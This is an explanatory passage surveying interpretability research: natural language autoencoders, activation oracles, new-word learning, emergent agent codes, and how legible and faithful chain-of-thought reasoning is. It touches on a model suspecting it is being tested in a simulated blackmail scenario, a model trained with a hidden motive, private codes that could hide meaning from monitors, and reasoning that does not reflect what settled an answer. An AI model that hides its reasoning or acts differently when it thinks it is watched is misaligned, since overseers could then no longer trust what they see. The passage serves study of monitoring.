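Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to improve the tool, so they collected opinions and did not measure how accurately the students understood the features. The study also did not include non-experts, such as newspaper editors. An editor would know more than the students about why an article counts as business news, but would first have to learn what features and activations are.

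## Translating internal states into sentences

Reading a sparse autoencoder's output takes training, because someone has to work out what each feature stands for. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose output is ordinary English. It compresses an activation into a short text and then rebuilds the activation from that text alone.

### From an activation to text and back

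Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target, stays as it is and supplies the activations. The verbaliser receives an activation at a point in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only these passages and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error

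L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it.

The reconstructor learns as most networks do, through small changes to its weights that reduce the error. The verbaliser needs a different procedure, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that led to the smallest errors.

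The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If using h̄ as every reconstruction gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

An unmodified copy of the target produces nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next word. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training to reduce the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6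 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Claude Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so its summaries were informed guesses about their contents. The verbaliser therefore learned to write plausible explanations before any part of the training tested whether they matched the activations.

### Why the text stays readable

The loss only compares two lists of numbers, not the text between them, so the text can be anything the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

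The initial training prevents this by teaching the verbaliser to start with coherent English. A penalty then discourages it from moving far from the word probabilities it had after that training. Copying the original text would be another way to get a small error without explaining anything. The verbaliser does sometimes quote the text, but it can't copy all of it because its output is shorter than the passages the activations come from.

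Readable text could still mean one thing to a person and another to the reconstructor. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and the other way round, and the reconstructor swapped the words back. Every rebuilt activation would be the same as before, but a person would read about the wrong animal. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the same holds for any reversible relabelling σ of the texts. If AV is the verbaliser, then

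(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

A high FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meaning. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs use such codes, and Anthropic's researchers found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, whereas a code that relied on particular English words should have stopped working. Denamganaï also gave the explanations to a reconstructor from a different model family. It did as well as the original reconstructor for one of two NLAs but worse on some tests for the other, which suggests that the second NLA had developed some private conventions.

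Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner initially trained an NLA on implausible explanations. Its final FVE was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a standard NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one. Explanations with very different content can evidently allow similarly accurate reconstruction.

### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before it began the second line. Researchers can check an explanation like this by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

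The researchers rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then scaled Δ to a chosen strength, added it to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model continue. In one case the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

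This worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers entirely replaced the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention them.

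The model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the edited state affects which number the model chooses, but point out that this state need not be a belief about rewards. It could equally be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the same edit would change the answer in either case.

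### False details

The explanation of the rhyme also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. Such errors are common and did not become rarer during training. The false details are usually related to the text's subject, which makes them easy to believe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read explanations for their themes and give little weight to individual names or quotations. They trust a claim more if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, since recurring claims were more often true. They also compare claims with the original text and look for independent evidence before relying on a conclusion.

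An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Explanations of its internal states repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, even before anything in the message hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed it by finding examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

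Claims about the model's own reasoning are harder to check. In a simulated blackmail test, one explanation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing like this. Whether it had such a suspicion cannot be checked from a transcript. The researchers found that explanations mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This is some evidence that the explanations reflect something about tests, but the NLA may be picking up the artificial style of the prompts instead of a suspicion.

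The reconstruction error only weakly indicates which claims are true. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, but the results for single texts were too noisy to be reliable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies the word "faithful" to individual claims instead of whole explanations, which suits texts that mix true and false statements.

Training can also reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward claims it could verify and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made the explanations vague. One source text announced an event of a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA's explanation placed the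 event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with constant supervision gave a correct but much less informative description, "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

Longer training did not reliably help either. As reconstruction kept improving, the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser replaced this information with details more useful for reconstruction.

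### What readers can learn from the explanations

None of these evaluations used lay readers. Language models did most of the grading in Anthropic's study, and the only people who checked the graders were two of the researchers. The readers in the other experiments were also language models.

In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

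Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations can also reveal information that a model has but does not report well. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. For nearly every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so a user could ask a better model these questions instead.

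Denamganaï tested whether a reader can tell a true account from a false one that sounds similar. A language model wrote a short, true description of one aspect of a conversation, then made up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims, for example by turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. Another language model read the NLA's explanation and picked the description that fitted it. The score is

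gain = (A − F)/(1 − F)

where A is the share of false versions that the reader ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half, and F is the same share when the explanation comes from a different conversation. If F is 0.56 and A is 0.615, the explanation closes about 12% of the gap to a perfect score.

The gain was 12% with explanations from one model's NLA and about 25% with those from another's. With the transcript instead of the explanation, it was 92% to 100%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction in their title, between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The false versions were deliberately close to the truth, so someone who only wants the general subject would do better than these figures suggest.

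A person who can read the transcript doesn't need an NLA for such questions. A more useful test is whether the explanations reveal something the transcript leaves out, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï found that a simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. On a similar task, Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs also stopped improving early in training. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's classifier suggests that activations contain at least some of this information and the explanations omit it, though the two studies used different models.

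Anthropic's announcement described the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and news reports repeated the word. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read such reports will treat an explanation as testimony, or take the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof of innocence. The announcement warned that explanations can be wrong, but that warning is easier to overlook than the fluent explanations themselves. No one has measured how much weight non-experts give these explanations.

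### Asking questions about an activation

Unlike an NLA, which describes activations without being given a specific question, an activation oracle is a language model that answers specific questions about another model's activations, such as "What is this person's favourite food?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks included answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, classifying texts and predicting the words just before or after an activation.

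The oracles could then find some information that did not appear in any text they had seen. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The researchers tried two wordings of the question and reported the result from the better one.

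The wording of the question given to an oracle matters a lot. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then gave an oracle activations from the words in which the model recommended walking, and worded the question three ways.

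| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The 11 answers of "walk" are unlikely to be guesses, even though the last question offers only two options, because the oracle answered "drive" in 83% of cases on unrelated activations. The sample is small and covers one model and one task. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded a question, their own oracles' scores changed less, by up to ten percentage points.

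A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers had asked an oracle whether Claude took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have generated a plausible but unfounded reply. They would also have had to suspect that it did before they could ask. The subject came up in the NLA's output without any such question.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested publicly released oracles and found that 49.4% of their answers were vague or generic. When an oracle had to predict the result of a sum, it often gave 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was −8,369. In another test, a model worked on 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version with necessary information missing. The researchers took activations from 54 phrases that were identical in both versions. If the oracle could read the model's state, its answers should have differed between versions, but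 they were the same in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle may therefore get some correct answers from nearby words that it recovers from the activation.

Someone without technical training would find it natural to ask an oracle questions but not know which wordings work. They also could not judge an answer's reliability from its tone, because the oracle answers even when the evidence is weak. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle's ratings of its own confidence were not useful. For free-text answers, the most reliable sign of a correct answer was how often twenty answers to the same question agreed.

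### Concepts without a word

NLAs and oracles describe activations in words people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that these words are not enough because people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. Researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the unit matches what people mean by sentiment. A new name, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, would remind readers that the two may differ.

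New words also save effort. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Useful words are specific enough to be informative but general enough to use often. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think explanations of AI should strike the same balance, with less detail than a list of every calculation but more than a loose remark about behaviour.

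One objection is that people can describe an unfamiliar concept by combining words they know. The paper concedes that this may be possible for any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. Its argument therefore shows that a new word would be convenient, but doesn't support the title's stronger claim that understanding is impossible without one. A new word also doesn't explain anything by itself. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had no names for them, and whatever they learned came from the puzzles.

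### Teaching a model a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to create such words. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. The researchers added one word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and kept the rest of the model fixed.

To teach the model a word for one-sentence answers, the researchers added "Give me a ~concept answer" to ordinary questions, where "~concept" stands for the new word. They paired each question with a one-sentence answer and the model's usual long answer. Training adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word to make the one-sentence answers more likely, without ever showing the model a definition.

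They then asked the model what the word meant. In one version, the model listed synonyms. In another, it answered twelve questions, such as what characterises "~concept" answers, and a stronger model condensed its replies into a definition.

A model can invent a definition as easily as it invents other things, so the researchers checked each one with a plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or definition and measured how far the answers changed:

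score = (x − base)/(training − base)

Here x is the measurement with the replacement, "base" is the model's usual behaviour, and "training" is the average in the training examples. A score exceeds 100% if the effect is stronger than in those examples.

| Concept taught | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
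| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked nearly as well as the new words on average, but synonyms did much worse, with the first one the model gave averaging only 25%. Some synonyms may reflect the numbers the new word started with more than how training changed them. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the numbers for "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

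In an earlier experiment with one-sentence answers, one of the synonyms was "lack", which the researchers took for a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer". Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, a score of (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2), or about 65%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter answers. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat". The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it changes models' behaviour in a way people would not expect from its meaning.

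A blog post on this work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, adds that asking Gemma for a "single-sentence" answer did not produce the same terse tone. The word "lack" may therefore have captured something about the training examples that the researchers' own description left out.

### Whether the definitions work on people

The plug-in test measures whether a text makes a model behave in a certain way, and the researchers ran it only on models. "Lack" does reasonably well on this test, but a person who heard that an AI gives "lack answers" would not know that the answers are short.

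Longer definitions are easier to understand, but they can still mislead. The one for wrong answers scored 127%. It consisted of instructions to be confused or unhelpful, and to give random words or strings of characters. The test measured only how wrong the answers were, so gibberish would score well. A person who read this definition would be poorly prepared for a fluent answer with a false date in it.

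People could take a version of the describability test. They would read a definition and two answers to the same question, one that the model gave with the new word in the prompt and one that it gave without it. They would then choose the answer that fits the definition. As with the groups of photographs, the two answers should be similar. A one-sentence answer is easy to tell from a 43-sentence answer, but asking people to tell the one-sentence answer from one in the "short" style would show whether the definition is precise.

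Most of the concepts in the study already had plain English names, which let the researchers check the results but made the study a weak test of the vocabulary argument. The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", which describes an answer to which Gemini gives a higher probability than it gives to a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this. The new word worked as an instruction to the model: 67% of Gemma's answers met the standard when the prompt contained it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Researchers could test whether people can learn the concept too by giving one group the model's definition and another group ten examples, then asking both groups to which of two new answers Gemini would give a higher probability.

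## How messages and written reasoning drift from ordinary language

The researchers who taught Gemma new words chose what each word should stand for, but usually nobody chooses the meanings when AI systems learn to send each other messages. Training rewards the systems for completing a task together, and if the reward depends only on success, any code the receiver can use is as good as English. The reasoning that language models write before they answer can also drift from ordinary language if training rewards only the answer.

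### Two codes with the same reward

Researchers often study such codes with the signalling game, which *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes as one of the simplest settings in the field. One network, the sender, sees an object and sends a message. A second network, the receiver, sees the message and several objects, and picks one of the objects. If it picks the sender's object, both networks get a reward. At first the messages mean nothing, but training makes successful exchanges more likely until the two networks share a code.

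Suppose the objects are four squares, and each message consists of two symbols, A or B. Here are two codes the networks could learn:

| Square | First code | Second code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large, bright | AA | AB |
| Large, dim | AB | BA |
| Small, bright | BA | AA |
| Small, dim | BB | BB |

In the first code, the first symbol gives the size and the second gives the brightness. In the second code, the first symbol gives the brightness, but the meaning of the second symbol depends on the first. B means "large" after A and "small" after B. A receiver that has learned either code always picks the right square, so both codes earn the full reward.

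The first code is compositional, which means that each symbol keeps its meaning whatever it is combined with. Of the 24 ways to give the four squares different messages, eight are compositional. If there are instead 64 objects that differ in three properties, each with four possible values, and messages have three symbols from an alphabet of four, only 82,944 of about 10⁸⁹ codes are compositional. A person would have to learn 12 meanings to use one of these, compared with up to 64 separate messages for any other code. These counts are not odds, because training doesn't pick codes at random, but the reward doesn't favour the rare codes that people would find easier.

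The same freedom let a teacher network and a student network that were trained together use a giraffe to mean "dog", and it let the text of some natural language autoencoders become garbled.

### Facebook's negotiating agents

Agents that start out using English can drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents at Facebook to negotiate how to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and could not see the other agent's values. Neither scored anything if they reported different deals at the end. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised with another agent and earned a reward for good deals.

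When the researchers updated both agents during practice, the messages drifted from human language. The paper has only one sentence about this. According to Fortune (2026), an agent might write something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest.

Facebook's researchers changed the settings because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said in WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) that the odd messages arose because the team had not included a reward for speaking the way a person would. But the *Telegraph* reported that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language, and many reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear. Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according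 to the news site BOOM.

To solve this, the researchers trained only one agent at a time, against a fixed partner that still imitated people. After every four updates to improve the agent's deals, they made one update on the human dialogues. They then had people negotiate with the finished agents. The table includes agents that also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, and failed negotiations count as zero points.

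| Agent | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Practice for reward | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Practice and simulation | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

All the agents could hold a conversation with people, and few people seemed to realise they were dealing with a machine. But the remedy requires thousands of human dialogues, and it keeps the practice partner from improving. The trained agents also reached fewer deals with people. Harder bargaining probably explains much of this, since the last kind of agent averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitators. It is therefore hard to tell from the table how much any remaining drift in language mattered.

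### Smaller vocabularies

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied agents that start with no language. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style (such as "dotted"), each with four possible values. The other must identify two of these properties by asking two questions, and every question and answer is a single symbol. In all three versions of the game, the agents earned nearly perfect rewards on the objects used in training.

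In the first version, each agent had 64 symbols. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as a serial number for the whole object. For a red, filled triangle, it could send 14 and then 31, or 40 and then 1. The agents had no agreed serial numbers for new objects, and they identified both properties in only 25.6% of tests on them.

The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, enough to give every property and value its own symbol. The agents instead used the first question to indicate which pair of properties was wanted, and the second answer had no meaning without the first, much like the second code for the squares.

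A compositional code appeared only in the third version, in which the answering agent had just four symbols and the researchers erased its memory after each question. Without a memory, it could not treat the first and second rounds differently, and the symbols then had stable meanings. The questioning agent used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. The answer 2 meant "square" after Y, and 4 meant "red" after X. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%.

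An agent without memory can't refer back to anything earlier in a conversation, so this remedy would rule out many useful tasks. People would still need a dictionary to read the code, because nobody could guess that 4 means "red".

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that could help to write one. The program groups messages by a property of the object and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. In the first code for the squares, every message about a large square starts with A and every message about a small one starts with B, so the program would find the symbols for size. In the second code, the messages for large squares are AB and BA, which differ in both positions, so it would find a rule for brightness but none for size. People can also give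 the program combinations of properties to look for, but they have to think of the right ones.

### Tests with people

Most of these codes use one-hot symbols, which are all equally far apart. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) instead let agents place each symbol at a point in space, so that symbols with similar meanings could lie close together. They trained agents on photographs of six kinds of animals and four kinds of vehicles. Agents still earned 0.75 of the reward for mistaking one animal for another, but nothing for mistaking an animal for a vehicle.

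People then saw a map with eight of the ten symbols labelled in English and a ninth left unlabelled. They had to decide whether the ninth stood for the animal in one picture or the vehicle in another. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the map came from a language model's representations of the English names, they were right 66% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.073). One-hot symbols have no meaningful positions, so people would have had to guess.

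The test was easy because people only had to see whether the new symbol was nearer to the animals or to the vehicles, and the agents had learned from the reward to keep those groups apart. The experiment doesn't show whether people could have told the symbol for "cat" from the symbol for "dog".

Placing similar meanings close together also makes them easier to confuse. In a game with nine landmarks and a noisy channel, agents using these symbols mixed up nearby landmarks more often, but distant ones less often. That is worthwhile when a near miss matters little, as in this game, but not when neighbouring symbols stand for drugs with similar names.

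Tucker and colleagues also tried to make agents understand people. They gave the symbols positions based on English words and added 100 labelled examples to the training. When people described a photograph in their own words, the receiving agent chose the right picture 70% of the time for kinds of objects it had seen in training and 56% for kinds it had not. It was right 93% of the time on the familiar kinds when the messages came from its own partner. The small amount of human language helped, but the agent still often misunderstood people.

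Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, tested whether people could use a code to complete a task. In the task, a child is lost on a grid, and a parent who sees only the nearby squares has at most 20 steps to find it. The child sends one symbol as a clue. Agents trained together used nine symbols, each for a different patch of the grid, and symbols that were close together in the code stood for nearby places. One group of people used this code, while another used one-hot symbols that appeared in the same layout on the screen but in a random order. Nobody told either group what the symbols meant.

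The analysis covered 76 people, who each played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent, always with an AI partner. Teams needed 12.74 steps on average with the ordered code and 13.64 with the one-hot code. The ordered code helped when people sent the messages (13.09 steps against 14.54), but the codes made no reliable difference when people read them. Karten and colleagues suggest that a person who gets a useless clue keeps exploring, while an AI parent does not. If so, people may have found the child in many rounds without understanding the symbol. People chose faster with practice, but the number of steps their teams needed did not clearly fall.

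A second experiment varied the number of messages. In a simulated road junction, 126 people each drove one car among others they could not see. A program translated the other cars' messages into warning triangles on the map. People got through without a crash in 74.6% of rounds when the cars sent messages all the time, 80.1% when they sent them about half the time and 79.1% when they sent them about 30% of the time. Since people saw triangles instead of the code, the experiment tested how many messages they could handle, but not whether they could have learned the code.

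### Why written reasoning can drift

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let x be a question, z the reasoning and y the right answer. The expected reward for that question is

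π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

where π gives the model's probabilities. The reasoning appears only in a sum over everything the model might write. If a garbled text leads to the right answer as reliably as a clear one, replacing the clear text with the garbled one leaves the reward unchanged.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example of this drift in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. In a more extreme example, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 found reasoning with fragments such as "Ear illusions". Such text may still contribute to a model's performance. Sullivan and Koller cite an earlier finding that a model performed considerably worse when the illegible parts of its reasoning were removed.

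They define drift as the average distance between the way people write and the way the model writes:

LD(π) = E[KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))]

Sullivan and Koller prove that when only the answer earns a reward, there is no upper limit on how far a model can drift from the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce. If the model instead learns to imitate a fixed collection of written solutions, drift has a finite limit, because the model can't keep moving away from people without also moving away from the collection. These results show how much drift training allows, but not whether a model will drift or how quickly.

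A third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. The definition of drift covers a model's answers as well as its reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that developers must choose between readable reasoning and good answers. Suppose people get a question wrong 10% of the time. As a model's chance of making the same mistake approaches zero, its measured drift grows without limit, even if every line it writes is plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model writes human-like reasoning and then correctly answers a problem people can't solve, its words must have changed meaning. But a model could also write a clear and correct argument that people hadn't found, and the definition would count that as drift even if a reader could follow it easily.

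Better evidence for a trade-off comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers found that penalizing language mixing made the reasoning more readable but the answers worse. No experiment has yet tested the third theorem.

### An experiment on drift

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards for correct answers in one group of runs and imitation of written solutions in another. To measure legibility, they showed three other small models part of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the first model's eventual answer. They scored each guess against that answer, even when the model had solved the problem incorrectly, because the aim was to test whether a reader could tell what answer the reasoning was leading to.

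| Model | Correct before training | Correct after imitation | Correct after rewards | Reasoning after rewards, compared with imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 8% | 32% | 23% | Harder to follow |
| Gemma | 3% | 24% | 12% | Harder to follow |
| Qwen | 61% | 63% | 79% | About the same |

In the first column, a problem counts as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models often kept writing after they had answered. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain in the reward runs came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn the task itself. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three models and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the other two in more ways than its starting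 score.

Runs of the same model also drifted in different directions. For Llama and Gemma, a model trained with rewards was worse at following the reasoning from other runs of the same model than a model trained by imitation was. A person who had learned to read the reasoning from one run might therefore have to start again with the next. But the readers in this experiment were all small language models, so it provides no direct evidence about people.

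### Whether weaker readers can follow

A reader who is less capable than the writer needs more steps spelled out. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured this by giving a weak model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and letting it finish the problem. Their score averages the weak model's accuracy over all the cut-off points:

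transfer = (1/n) Σ_x μ(x)

where μ(x) is the accuracy after the weak model has seen x% of the steps, and n is the number of cut-off points. If the weak model gets 20% of problems right after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 90% after all of it, the score is 55%. Reasoning that jumps to the answer in the last line would score much lower.

They applied this to 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. More accurate models tended to have less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th out of 12 for transfer. There were exceptions to this pattern. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer.

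Helpful reasoning was often long. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for transfer, used 5,716 tokens on average, while Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh, used 686. The rankings stayed similar when the researchers controlled for length, and when they excluded every part of the reasoning in which the correct answer had already appeared. But people, unlike weak models, get tired of reading, so a person might prefer a short explanation with a few gaps to a complete one that is eight times as long.

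The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the hardest problems, where drift matters most if Sullivan and Koller are right. The study also excluded GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Users may find these summaries easy to read, but that is little evidence that the full reasoning is easy to read too.

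### Which steps made a difference

Even reasoning that anyone can follow may not reveal what produced the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this for individual steps. They stopped a model just before a step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They did the same just after the step. The difference is the step's importance, which in reinforcement learning is called its advantage:

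A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after the model adds step a.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and both steps read like routine checks. The first possible error was in the problem setup, and mentioning it did not change the model's chance of reaching the final answer. The second was in the coordinates of a point, and finding a wrong sign there raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

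Important steps were rare. In the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked larger language models to find these steps from the text. The best one did better than random guessing, but its score was only a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

Models that the researchers trained for this purpose did better, mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55–60% were important when the answer was wrong, compared with 8–16% when it was right. Du and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arises because wrong answers often appear suddenly in the last step, which is easy to spot. The idea that led to a correct answer is harder to find, and is also what a student or a mathematician would most want to know.

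A step can be essential to an argument but have no importance in this sense. If a model would almost certainly have worked out the same intermediate result anyway, writing it down doesn't change the likely outcome. A reader who points to that step has understood the argument but has not found what decided the outcome.

Sometimes no step in the written reasoning determines the answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about personal conflicts, in which most people had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. They then added a hint that the answer was no. The share of answers that agreed with the hint rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of responses with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. The model still wrote out reasons, but in most cases the hint had probably settled the answer before the model wrote any of them.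 This experiment measures the gap between legibility and faithfulness, although the judges were again language models, not people.

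## What people without technical training take from explanations

Researchers who test people instead of language models use "understanding" to mean several different things. Suppose a bank's program gives an applicant, Alex, a score of 31 and an explanation. Understanding could mean that Alex feels he understands the score, or that he reads the explanation correctly, including noticing what it leaves out. It could also mean that he can predict the score the program would give if his circumstances changed, or that he makes a better decision, such as which debt to pay off before he applies again.

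*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that studies with non-experts typically measure how well people perform a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how they rate their own understanding and trust. People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The measures don't include whether people read the explanation correctly, and someone who misreads it completely can still perform well by following good advice.

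### Confidence without better answers

People usually rate their own understanding higher when they get an explanation, according to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies. The evidence that explanations increase trust is weaker. About half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with a randomly generated one, found an increase.

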